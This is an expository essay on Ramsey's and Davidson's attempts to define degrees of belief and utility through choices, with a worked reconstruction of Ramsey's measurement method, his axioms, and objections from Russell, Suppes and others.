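# Defining belief and preference by behaviour: Ramsey, Davidson and the question of neural states

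## The question and the concepts it needs

A behavioural definition of belief fixes what a person believes, and how strongly, by what that person would choose to do. The main difficulty is that different combinations of belief and preference can lead to the same choice. A woman who takes an umbrella on a grey morning may be nearly sure that it will rain and mind getting wet only a little, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. A neighbour who sees her take the umbrella cannot tell which is true.

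Her choice has two causes, a belief and a desire, and the neighbour sees neither. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) wrote in a 1980 essay that we choose one action over another because of how much we value its possible consequences and how likely we think they are if we act that way. If the neighbour knew how much the woman minds getting wet, he could infer something about her view of the weather, and if he knew her view of the weather, he could infer something about her tastes, but he starts out knowing neither. He could ask her, but then he would have to judge whether she is sincere and what she means by her words, which are further facts about her mind.

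Frank Ramsey (1903–30), a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, showed how an observer might escape this circle. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published after his death, he took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. He then sketched a procedure for working out both a person's beliefs and their values from their choices between suitably designed options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), the essay drew little discussion until after 1954, when Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* and the subjective view of probability became prominent.

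Davidson also began in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* dates his book on experiments in decision-making to 1957, when he was at Stanford and had not yet done the work on action and language he is known for. His later project, radical interpretation, poses a harder version of the umbrella problem. An interpreter must work out what a speaker believes, wants and means without knowing any of these beforehand, but identifying her beliefs requires knowing what her words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's response was the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the speaker largely consistent and largely right about what is in plain view. He came to rely on preferring true as his basic evidence, which is the attitude a speaker has when she would rather one sentence were true than another. He thought an observer could detect this attitude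 before knowing what either sentence means.

If a person's choices determine what she believes, it is not obvious what role her brain plays in her beliefs beyond producing those choices. Her brain may or may not contain a state that we could identify as, for example, her belief that it will rain. One can treat the behavioural definition either as a guide to finding such a state or as a reason not to look for one.

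### Degrees of belief, utilities and gambles

Belief comes in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a proposition, which is anything that can be true or false. A credence of 1 is certainty that the proposition is true, and 0 is certainty that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses the example of Sophia, who believes to degree 0.55 that tomorrow will be sunny in Vienna. On the dominant theory, an ideal reasoner's credences obey the laws of probability, so Sophia should believe to degree 0.45 that it will not be sunny. The theory does not accurately describe how people think.

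A preference is a ranking, without numbers, of one option or outcome above another. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, and it works like a temperature on a thermometer. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit the two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. A scale of this kind, called an interval scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so only comparisons of differences are meaningful. If *u* is a correct utility scale for someone, then so is any scale that multiplies *u* by a positive number and adds a constant.

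A gamble is an option that gives one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of those outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence that it will occur. For a gamble on a proposition *p*, with outcomes *A* and *B*, this comes to

expected utility = credence in *p* × utility of *A* + (1 − credence in *p*) × utility of *B*

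Leaving an umbrella at home is a gamble on rain. Suppose that the woman puts staying dry with her hands free at 100, carrying an umbrella at 90 whatever the weather, and getting soaked at 0. Her credence in rain is only 0.2. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella behind is then

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80

which is less than 90, so she takes it. Her brother agrees with her about the 100 and the 90, but a soaking bothers him much less and he puts it at 75. He is also fairly sure of rain, with a credence of 0.8. For him the same option comes to

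0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 80

and he takes an umbrella too. Doubling all the utilities and adding 7 would change every figure without changing either decision. (The woman would then compare 167 with 187.) Nor does it help to offer the two of them heavier and heavier umbrellas, since both will go without at the same point, when carrying one drops below 80. The choices depend on credence and dislike multiplied together, and a small credence with a large dislike gives the same product as a large credence with a small one.

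An observer needs a different kind of choice to tell the sister and brother apart, and much of Ramsey's method is about constructing such choices. It relies on an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything. For most people, how a coin lands in an empty room would qualify, but whether it rains would not.

Ramsey began with preferences and had to derive numerical credences and utilities from them. This requires a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. Other conditions are more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Ramsey's eight axioms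 is that any two outcomes have a third whose utility lies exactly halfway between theirs. Such theorems usually come with a result about uniqueness, or how far the preferences narrow down the possible descriptions. In Ramsey's case, the preferences fix the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

### Evidence, measurement and constitution

The claim that choices show what a person believes can be read in three ways, and an argument for one reading may not support the others.

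On the mildest reading, choices are evidence for beliefs. Few people would dispute this, and it needs no special theory of what a belief is. Davidson held that a belief and a desire together explain an action by causing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch controls it. If beliefs cause actions, actions are evidence for beliefs, as smoke is evidence for fire. Such evidence can mislead, since a woman carrying an umbrella may be returning it to a friend rather than expecting rain. What she read in the forecast and what she said at breakfast are also evidence of what she believes.

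A stronger claim is that choices measure beliefs. A measurement has to produce a number, which requires a theory connecting the reading with the quantity. A thermometer works because mercury expands in a regular way with heat, and Ramsey's procedure works to the extent that people maximize expected utility, which he admitted was an idealization. An older and simpler method uses bets. It infers Sophia's credence that tomorrow will be sunny from the highest price she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if it is. This method has known faults. For example, Sophia might happily stake $5.50 against $4.50 on sunshine but refuse to stake $550,000 against $450,000, at the same odds and with the same confidence, because she could lose her standard of living on the larger bet. Ramsey avoided this fault by letting people gamble for outcomes they value instead of for money.

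The example also shows why measuring a belief is different from saying what it consists in. If Sophia's willingness to bet can change while her credence stays the same, the two cannot be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this conclusion, and agrees with the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek in treating credences as unobservable theoretical quantities that we should take as basic. The inference is sound for bets in dollars. But it does not yet refute a definition of credence by a person's dispositions to choose among all possible gambles, with utilities for stakes, because one refused bet reflects only a small part of those dispositions.

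The strongest claim is about constitution. It says that having a belief of a certain strength, or credence, consists in being disposed to choose in certain ways. On this view, two people with exactly the same dispositions to choose could not differ in what they believe. Ramsey came close to saying this about full belief. In 1927 he wrote that one could say that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous and mean merely that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences.

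It is harder to tell whether Ramsey held the same view of partial belief. He wrote that talk of degrees of belief has "no precise meaning" until someone specifies how to measure them, which suggests that the measuring procedure supplies the definition. But he also called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, which suggests that a belief is something beyond its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he plausibly meant that partial beliefs are patterns of behaviour or dispositions to behave, or at least that they can be defined mainly in such terms. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript from 1929, he moved away from psychology altogether and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

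*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, takes up Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg's point that a representation theorem proves only that a person can be represented as having certain credences and utilities, not that she has them. Some economists are content with this, and read decision theory only as a description of people who choose as if they had credences. To conclude that people actually have beliefs and desires, one must add the philosophical premise that having them amounts to being representable in this way, and the theorem does not support that premise.

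### What kind of thing a belief might be

Philosophers of mind disagree about that premise and about what, if anything, lies behind the choices. Behaviourists hold that having a belief is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists hold that a belief is a state with a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. For example, seeing dark clouds tends to cause the belief that it will rain, and this belief, combined with the wish to stay dry, leads a person to take an umbrella. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists think that something inside the person fills this role, but the role does not determine what that thing must be made of.

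Interpretivism is the view that a person has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of her assigns. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who call it interpretationism, describe an ideal interpreter who starts with every physical truth about a person but no knowledge of her mind, and works out her beliefs and desires using principles such as charity. They count both Davidson and David Lewis as interpretivists. Lewis was also a functionalist, so a philosopher can be both. Interpretivists also tend to assign a person's beliefs together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* includes a passage in which Davidson denied that one could assign beliefs to a person one at a time from her choices or words, since each belief makes sense only alongside her other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears.

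Type identity is the claim that a kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. If it holds for the belief that it will rain, then everyone with that belief is in the same kind of brain state, and a neuroscientist who had learned to recognize that state in one person could look for it in another. Token identity is the weaker claim that each instance of a mental state is some physical instance. The woman's belief this morning and her brother's are then each a brain state, but the two states need not share anything a neuroscientist would recognize. Davidson accepted token identity but denied that strict laws connect the mental with the physical, a combination he called anomalous monism.

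In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, the 1980 essay that sets out the problem of the two causes, Davidson thought it was too much to expect anyone to reduce belief, desire and meaning to something behavioural or neurological, or to one another. He did more than any other philosopher to extend Ramsey's method, but he used choices as evidence and declined to define belief as a disposition to choose.

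Davidson applied the same caution to machines. In her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell compares knowing a computer's program with knowing an animal's neurophysiology. She reports his view that neither is enough by itself to justify crediting the computer or animal with a network of concepts, because an interpreter also needs to know how it has dealt with the world around it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks nevertheless often start with the network's internal activity. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from that activity.

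## Why Ramsey located degree of belief in action rather than feeling

Ramsey's account of degree of belief began with a disagreement about probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that probability is a logical relation between propositions, which people can sometimes perceive. Ramsey replied in "Truth and Probability" that he perceived no such relations, and he suspected that other people didn't either, because they agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. He instead treated the theory of probability as a logic of partial belief. But a rule that someone with certain evidence should believe a proposition to degree 2/3 means nothing until we know what a belief of that degree is, which Ramsey tries to explain in the third part of the essay.

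Measuring belief requires ordering beliefs from weaker to stronger and then assigning numbers to them. Even the ordering involves some fiction. A person may feel no difference in weight between one parcel and a second, or between the second and a third, and still feel that the third is heavier than the first. Physicists nevertheless treat things equal to the same thing as equal to each other, so they cannot mean that the things feel equal. Ramsey thought psychologists could make the same assumption about beliefs. It is easy to number the ends of the scale and the midpoint, where a person believes a proposition and its opposite equally. It is harder to say what makes a belief two-thirds of certainty, or twice as strong as the belief in its opposite.

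Ramsey did not expect a perfectly exact measure of belief. He thought that different ways of measuring a belief might give somewhat different results, with larger discrepancies for some beliefs than for others, and he compared this to the measurement of time. Einstein showed that two accurate clocks that travel differently between the same events can record different times, though people had supposed that all the ordinary ways of measuring the interval would agree if carried out properly. The ordinary notion of a time interval is still good enough for most purposes. Ramsey's remark that degrees of belief have no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure them is part of this comparison. It is weaker than it sounds out of context, because a physicist can accept Einstein's point without thinking that clocks create the intervals they measure.

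### The case against feelings

One possible view is that people can feel how strongly they believe something, and that the degree of a belief is the intensity of this feeling. Patrick Suppes (2006) notes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that David Hume had already held a view of this kind. Hume thought that a belief has more force and liveliness than something merely imagined.

Ramsey rejected the view that the strength of a belief is the intensity of a feeling. He thought it would be inconvenient to put numbers on feelings, but his main objection was that the view is false. "No one feels strongly about things he takes for granted," he wrote. A man crossing his kitchen feels no conviction that the floor will hold him, though he is surer of this than of the football result he argues about passionately. A defender of the view could answer that the man would feel certain if someone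 asked him about the floor. But then the strength of his belief would consist in a disposition to have a feeling, rather than in a feeling he has while crossing the room.

Ramsey also argued that feelings would give the wrong scale for probability. He took the unit of such a scale to be the smallest difference a person can notice. The step from 1/3 to 1/2 is as large as the step from 2/3 to 5/6, but he saw no reason to think that both steps contain the same number of noticeable changes in feeling. A probability of 1/3 does have a clear connection with a bet at odds of 2 to 1. So even if people could measure their feelings of conviction, the theory of probability would still need a way to measure belief as a basis for action.

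Suppes thinks Ramsey dismissed the measurement of feelings too quickly. Ramsey did not mention a theory that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published in 1921 for measuring sensations, such as the loudness of a sound, which allowed for the limits of what people can notice. Wiener's work weakens the objection that feelings are hard to assign numbers to, but it does not show that feelings of conviction would add up as probabilities must, or that people have such feelings about everything they believe.

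### A causal property, and Russell's objections to it

Having rejected the view that degree of belief is a feeling, Ramsey concluded that it is a causal property of the belief. He described this property, admittedly vaguely, as the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief. For example, a traveller who thinks he is on the right road may still cross a field to ask someone the way, but the surer he is, the less far he will go to ask.

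Bertrand Russell had considered a version of this idea for belief in general, rather than partial belief, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He tried to make his definition as physiological and behaviourist as possible by defining belief by its power to cause voluntary movements, but then rejected it on two grounds.

One objection to defining belief by action was that a belief may be actively present in someone's mind without causing any voluntary movement. Ramsey thought this missed the point, because his proposal concerned what a belief would lead to in suitable circumstances. A lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. Similarly, someone who believes that the earth is round may rarely think about it, but the belief would guide her if she had to plan a voyage.

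The comparison with arsenic answers Russell's point about beliefs that produce no action, but a belief can have effects other than action. *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of the Gifford Lectures on belief, objects that people use their beliefs as premises in many kinds of inference, not only in deciding what to do. A historian who comes to think a letter is a forgery will revise her opinion of its supposed author, even if no practical decision depends on it. Ramsey could reply that the new opinion would affect what she did in some circumstances. But a full account of the belief's causal properties would then have to include its effects on her other beliefs.

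Russell's other argument was harder to answer. A person can believe a proposition or merely consider it, and the content is the same in both cases. Russell, for example, had considered the possibility that someone would invite him to become King of Georgia, but he did not believe it. If believing leads to movements and considering does not, the two must already differ in themselves, since states that were exactly alike would have exactly the same effects. A definition that mentions only the effects therefore leaves out the difference that produces them. On Russell's account, this difference involved a feeling of belief. He argued that the feeling had to stand in a specific relation to the content. If it only had to occur alongside the content, someone with a feeling of memory would be remembering every proposition in her mind at the time.

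Ramsey accepted that beliefs must differ from other ideas in more than their effects. But he argued that we might know little or nothing about this underlying difference and still want to talk about the difference in effects, which is important and easy to observe. His example was a wire joining zinc and copper plates standing in acid. The wire deflects a nearby magnetic needle, and people called the current larger or smaller according to how far the needle moved. They could measure the current this way while only guessing at what it was.

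Suppes uses this comparison against Ramsey. James Clerk Maxwell had treated electric current as an unknown cause, but he regarded this as a limit of existing knowledge and wanted a theory that would include the mechanism between the cause and its effects. Suppes argues that belief needs the same treatment, and that Ramsey gave no serious account of how beliefs form or how people tell them from products of the imagination. The history of physics partly supports both men. Physicists eventually found that the current in a wire is a drift of electrons, and their earlier measurements helped them find this. The example shows that one can measure a quantity before knowing its nature, but it gives no reason to stop investigating that nature once the quantity can be measured.

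Another objection was that no one can measure how a person *would* act, because it is hypothetical. Ramsey answered by comparing degree of belief to electric intensity, the force that would act on a unit charge placed at a given point. Physicists assign a value to the intensity even at points where there is no charge. Measurement raises a similar practical difficulty in both cases, since placing a charge can disturb the field, much as offering a bet can change the opinion it was meant to reveal.

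### How close Ramsey came to behaviourism

Ramsey's reply to Russell separates him from strict behaviourists. A strict behaviourist can agree that something in the body explains a person's behaviour, but would not count it as part of her belief. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a property of the belief, and he granted that beliefs differ internally from other ideas. He allowed that how far we would act on a belief may depend on the strength of some feeling, though he could not say which. He thought one could reasonably hold that a feeling distinguishes believing from not believing, but he could not find one that distinguishes believing more firmly from believing less firmly.

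Ramsey's example of the chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar sounds more behaviourist. It comes from his part of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. More generally, one might call any actions a belief that *p* if they are useful exactly when *p* is true.

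He then set this sort of belief aside, without denying its importance, to discuss beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. Such a belief consists of words, spoken or imagined, together with a feeling of belief or disbelief. In a footnote he let readers replace "feeling" with another term, such as "specific quality".

But Ramsey still thought that the causes and, especially, the effects of a belief are what matter about it. For example, feeling belief towards the words "it is not raining" and feeling disbelief towards the words "it is raining" are different mental events, but on his view they express the same attitude because they share many causes and effects. He added that believing a given proposition does not always lead to the same action, and may lead to action only in particular circumstances. This view is closer to functionalism than to behaviourism, since it identifies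 an attitude by the causal role of something that happens in the person's mind.

### Whether people can introspect their degrees of belief

Ramsey expected the objection that people know how strongly they believe things, and could know this only by introspection. He replied that when someone judges the strength of her belief, she is often really judging how she would act in hypothetical circumstances, which she can do without detecting a feeling. Whatever determines how she would act might also cause her to have a correct opinion about how she would act, without ever entering her consciousness.

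In *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, Dogramaci (2016) accepts Ramsey's point about feelings but defends introspection. People can rarely give exact figures, but they can say they are nearly sure of one thing, doubtful of another and about evenly divided on a third. Dogramaci thinks they have a special way of knowing this about themselves, and tests the idea against four theories of introspection.

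On the self-scanning theory, the brain has a mechanism that reliably detects its own mental states, which could include degrees of belief. Ramsey suggested something close to this. On the constitutivist theory, part of believing something is being disposed to believe that one believes it, and this could extend to beliefs of different strengths.

The other two theories at first seem less able to account for degrees. Peter Carruthers holds that people interpret their own minds much as they interpret other people's, but with extra evidence such as inner speech. On the transparency theory, which Gareth Evans inspired, a person finds out whether she believes there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one. Dogramaci combines these theories with credal expressivism, the view that someone who says "Ed is probably late" expresses a fairly high degree of belief that Ed is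 late rather than describing her own mind. So a person who finds herself thinking that there will probably be a war can infer that she has a high degree of belief that there will be one.

Introspection may also supply numbers. Suppose someone judges a die to be a third as likely to land on 2 as on an even number, and judges the same of 4 and of 6. Dogramaci argues that she plausibly expresses three degrees of belief that add up to her degree of belief in an even number, as the laws of probability require. He admits that the method helps less where possibilities do not divide so neatly. A football fan, for example, may have no comparable way to tell whether his confidence that one team or the other will win equals the sum of his confidence in each.

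Dogramaci makes a good case that Ramsey's remarks about feelings do not rule out introspection. But he is explaining how people know their degrees of belief, and he leaves open whether a functionalist theory is right about what those degrees are. A person could know by introspection how strongly she believes something even if that strength were a causal property. The example of the die also assumes that one belief can be half as strong as another. If someone sincerely calls two outcomes equally likely but consistently acts as if one were twice as likely, we can't tell from her words alone which ratio correctly measures her beliefs.

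### A useful psychology that is false

Ramsey needed a rule connecting beliefs with actions before he could use actions to measure belief. He began with the theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want, so that their desires and opinions completely determine what they do. He said psychologists had abandoned this theory, but he thought it came fairly close to the truth in the cases that concerned him, especially in people's self-conscious or professional lives. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although physicists know it to be false.

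To allow for uncertainty, Ramsey added what he called a law of psychology, that people act on expected value. He defined a person's degree of belief in a proposition as the weight she gives it when she acts this way, and he acknowledged that this definition presupposes the law. One could therefore explain almost any single choice by picking a suitable weight. The definition has more content when it covers several choices. If a woman treats rain as having a probability of 0.2 when she leaves her umbrella at home, she should give it the same weight when she decides, with the same information, whether to cancel a picnic.

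An approximate law may be good enough for measurement, as Newton's laws are for building a bridge. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that degrees of belief consist only in such choices. If no one follows the law exactly, either no one has exact degrees of belief or the definition describes an idealized person. The comparison with time intervals suggests that Ramsey could accept some inexactness. But by the time of his 1929 postscript he was dissatisfied with the psychology itself. Suppes quotes his admission there that the essay's defect was to treat partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure, and that this sort of psychology "goes a very little way".

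## How Ramsey derives values and beliefs from choices

Ramsey first showed how to measure a belief with the example of the traveller who might cross a field to ask the way. The traveller has come to a crossroads and taken the road he thinks is right, and he sees someone in the distance who would know. Ramsey measured his confidence by the greatest distance he would walk to ask. Let *r* be the value to the traveller of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f(d)* the cost to him of walking *d* yards. If he asks, he is sure to go the right way but has to make the walk, so asking is worth *r* − *f(d)*. If he believes to degree *p* that he is already on the right road, going on without asking has an expected utility of *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*. At the greatest distance he would walk, the two options are equally good, which gives

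*p* = 1 − *f(d)* / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose he values reaching the right place at 10 and reaching the wrong one at 0, and the longest walk he would accept lowers the value of the trip by 2. His degree of belief is then 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

The formula works only if we already know what the traveller wants and how much, so it does not solve the umbrella problem. Ramsey had to measure values first, without relying on any belief he had not yet measured.

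Money is a ready-made scale of value, and Ramsey thought betting for money was a fundamentally sound way to measure belief. But Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004) that Ramsey also found it inexact and not general enough. Large stakes can deter people, as they deterred Sophia, and some people enjoy betting while others dislike it.

Ramsey used the things people want as the stakes. He imagined an experimenter who could persuade the subject that he had the power of the Almighty, and who offered her a choice between whole courses of the world. In a smaller example, Nora can spend the afternoon by the sea (A), at the cinema (C), gardening (D) or doing her accounts (B), and she prefers them in that order. We cannot tell from the order how much better one afternoon is than another.

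### Finding an even chance

Ramsey's first step was to find something that Nora believes to degree 1/2. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin, and offers her a choice between these gambles:

- A if the coin lands heads, B if it lands tails
- B if the coin lands heads, A if it lands tails

She prefers A to B, so if she thought heads more likely she would choose to have A on heads, and if she thought tails more likely she would choose to have it on tails. If she is indifferent, she must think them equally likely. With *h* for her degree of belief in heads, and A and B for the values of the two afternoons, her indifference means that

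*h* × A + (1 − *h*) × B = *h* × B + (1 − *h*) × A

This simplifies to (2*h* − 1) × (A − B) = 0. Since A and B differ in value, *h* must be 1/2. If Nora liked the two afternoons equally, she would be indifferent whatever she thought of the coin, so we couldn't infer her belief about the coin from her choice.

Nobody has told Nora that the coin is fair. By contrast, the similar method of measuring utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 used gambles whose probabilities were given in advance. According to *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008), the philosopher Brian Skyrms credits Ramsey with finding deeper foundations for expected utility than they did.

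The argument also assumes that the coin is ethically neutral, meaning that an afternoon by the sea is worth the same to Nora after heads as after tails. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes a gamble where this sort of assumption fails. In his example, someone gets a puppy if puppies spread disease and kittens do not, and a kitten otherwise. She would want the puppy less if puppies did spread disease, so her choice between gambles would reflect more than her belief and her general liking for puppies.

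### Building a scale of value

The coin lets us compare differences in value using only a person's preferences. For any four outcomes W, X, Y and Z, Ramsey defined the difference between W and X as equal to the difference between Y and Z if the person is indifferent between "W if heads, Z if tails" and "X if heads, Y if tails". Heads and tails have equal weight, so her indifference means that W + Z = X + Y, and therefore that W − X = Y − Z.

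We can choose the scale's zero and unit freely, so we set A = 1 and B = 0. We then look for an outcome that Nora finds exactly as good as an even gamble on A or B. If that outcome is the cinema (C), the step from A to C equals the step from C to B, so C = 0.5. If she finds gardening (D) exactly as good as an even gamble on C or B, then D lies midway between them and D = 0.25. We can make the scale as fine as we like by finding more midpoints.

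Bradley also describes how to extend the scale past both ends. Suppose Nora is indifferent between doing her accounts for certain and an even gamble between an afternoon by the sea and an afternoon with toothache. The accounts are worth 0 and the afternoon by the sea is worth 1, so the afternoon with toothache must be worth −1 for the gamble to average 0.

### From values to beliefs

We can now measure Nora's belief in something other than the coin. She is waiting for a train, and finds gardening for certain exactly as good as the gamble "A if the train is late, B if it is not". Ramsey defined her degree of belief in any proposition *p* as

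(value of the sure thing − value if not-*p*) / (value if *p* − value if not-*p*)

For the train, the formula gives (0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0), so she believes to degree 0.25 that it will be late. The formula is the expected utility rule solved for the degree of belief. It gives the same answer whatever zero and unit we choose, because a change of zero cancels out in the subtractions and a change of unit cancels out in the division. The same kind of gamble on rain would distinguish the sister and brother who both took umbrellas. She would find it as good as an outcome a fifth of the way from the worse prize to the better one, while he would find it as good as an outcome four-fifths of the way.

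Ramsey had to assume that the measured degree of belief does not depend on the prizes either. If Nora believes to degree 0.25 that the train will be late, then the value of "C if it is late, B if it is not" should lie a quarter of the way from B to C, at 0.125. If she valued it at 0.2, the two gambles would give different degrees for the same belief, and the definition would fail.

A late train is not ethically neutral, since it might spoil an afternoon by the sea. Ramsey dealt with this in a footnote, where he required the prize for *p* to include the fact that *p* is true, and the prize for not-*p* to include the fact that *p* is false. So A must mean an afternoon by the sea after a late train, and B an afternoon of accounts after a punctual train. We can suppose that Nora still values them at 1 and 0.

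### What the axioms do

Nora's choices were convenient ones. Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must meet for the scale of value to exist at all.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is an ethically neutral proposition that the person believes to degree 1/2. | Supplies the coin. |
| 2 | All such propositions give the same results, and equal differences run in the same direction. | Makes it irrelevant which coin we use. |
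| 3 | If one option is as good as another, and that one is as good as a third, the first is as good as the third. | Allows us to substitute equally good options for each other. |
| 4 | If A − B equals C − D, and C − D equals E − F, then A − B equals E − F. | Makes differences in value behave like differences between numbers. |
| 5 | For any outcome and any difference in value, exactly one value lies at that distance from the outcome in a given direction. | Allows us to copy an interval to another part of the scale. |
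| 6 | Any two outcomes have exactly one value halfway between them. | Allows us to divide the scale. |
| 7 | Any progression has a limit. | Probably closes gaps in the scale. |
| 8 | No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. | Allows a finite number of equal steps to reach any outcome. |

The axiom about limits is obscure because Ramsey gave it only a few words. Elliott guesses that Ramsey meant that every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome, which the definition of belief requires anyway. Bradley omits the axiom from his reconstruction as redundant. The axiom about halfway values is clearer but very demanding. Once Nora has an outcome halfway in value between A and B, she must have another halfway between that one and B, and so on, so she needs infinitely many outcomes that differ in value.

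Ramsey did not prove that the axioms were sufficient. He thought that filling in the details would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley's reconstruction shows how the proof would go, using a theory of measurement developed by the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The theory applies to anything whose differences we can put in order. If the order has the right structure, we can assign numbers so that larger differences between the numbers always match larger differences between the things, and we can choose only the zero and unit freely. One requirement is that if one difference is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first must be larger than the third. Bradley shows that Ramsey's axioms, slightly strengthened, give Nora's preferences between coin gambles this structure.

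Bradley separates two uses of such a theorem. One is to argue that a rational person ought to maximize expected utility. Ramsey's axioms are poorly suited to this, because the requirement that equal differences behave like equal numbers has little appeal as a rule of reason to someone who does not already accept the theory. The other is to state when measurement is possible, which the axioms do well. If Nora's preferences don't satisfy them, this may mean only that Ramsey's procedure cannot assign her a complete scale of values, not that her reasoning is at fault.

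### Conditional belief and the laws of probability

Ramsey still had to show that the degrees he had defined obey the laws of probability. For this he needed conditional belief, such as how strongly Nora believes that the connecting bus will wait, given that the train is late. Suppose she is indifferent between these options:

- C if the train is late, B if it is not
- A if the train is late and the bus waits, B if the train is late and the bus leaves, B if the train is not late

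Both options give her B if the train is on time, so they differ only if it is late. In that case she is comparing C for certain with a gamble on the bus. Her degree of belief that the bus will wait, given a late train, is therefore (C − B) / (A − B), or 0.5. Ramsey warned that she might not believe it to the same degree if she learned that the train was late, because the news might also change her other opinions.

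The rule for multiplying probabilities now follows. Nora believes to degree 0.25 that the train will be late, so "C if the train is late, B if it is not" is worth 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The bus gamble is equally good, and it gives A if the train is late and the bus waits, and B otherwise, so she must believe to degree 0.125 that both will happen. This is her degree of belief that the train will be late multiplied by her degree of belief that the bus will wait if the train is late. The same reasoning works for any two degrees of belief *x* and *y*, with an outcome worth *y* in place of C and a result of *x* × *y*.

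Degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation must add up to 1, because "A if the train is late, B if it is not" is the same option as "B if the train is not late, A if it is". Nora values this option at 0.25, so under the second description her degree of belief that the train will not be late is (0.25 − 1) / (0 − 1), or 0.75. By the same argument, she must believe to degree 0.5 that the bus will leave if the train is late. Her degree of belief that the train will be late and the bus will leave is therefore 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Her degree of belief that the train will be late and the bus will wait is also 0.125, and the two add up to 0.25, her degree of belief that the train will be late, as the addition rule for probabilities requires.

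Ramsey's proof relies on definitions that already assume some of the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that his definition of belief presupposes that a person's degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and that his definition of conditional belief presupposes the usual formula for conditional probability. Ramsey showed that the laws of probability hold for anyone his method can measure, but not that it can measure everyone or that rational people must maximize expected utility. Bradley thinks this gap weakens Ramsey's claim that probability theory is the logic of partial belief but does little harm to Ramsey's method of measurement.

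Ramsey added that if someone broke the laws, her choices would depend on how others described her options, and a cunning bettor could arrange bets that left her worse off whatever happened. Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose Nora believed to degree 0.25 that the train would be late, but to degree 0.85 that it would not. She would value the gamble above at 0.25 under one description and at 0.15 under the other. A bettor could sell it to her for 0.25 under the first description and buy it back for 0.15 under the second, and she would lose 0.1 whether or not the train was late.

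Ramsey's proof relies on preferences alone and does not use this remark as a premise. The remark explains why violating the laws counts as inconsistency. Someone who violates them gives the same option two different values, even if they never meet a bettor.

### Doubts about ethically neutral propositions

Nearly all of this depends on the coin, and critics doubt that any proposition is ethically neutral. Ramsey defined the idea using Ludwig Wittgenstein's logical atomism, the view that the world consists of simple, mutually independent facts. An atomic proposition states one such fact. It is ethically neutral for Nora if she is always indifferent between two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. Few philosophers now believe that the world divides into facts of this kind.

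The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that almost no proposition would qualify as ethically neutral. He did not care whether the politician Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs, but he would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott replies that this misreads Ramsey's definition, which compares two worlds that differ only in whether the number is even, so the bet must pay the same in both. But this reply makes sense only if the number of hairs can change while the payout stays the same, and Ramsey needed atomism to allow that.

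Bradley's definition avoids atomism. Under it, a proposition *P* is ethically neutral if, for every other proposition *Q*, the person is indifferent between *Q*, *Q* with *P* true, and *Q* with *P* false. (Elliott adds that *Q* must be compatible with both *P* and its negation.) Bradley doubts that any proposition meets this standard exactly, but he thinks some come close, such as the proposition that there is a dust storm on Mars, which has no influence on his concerns on Earth.

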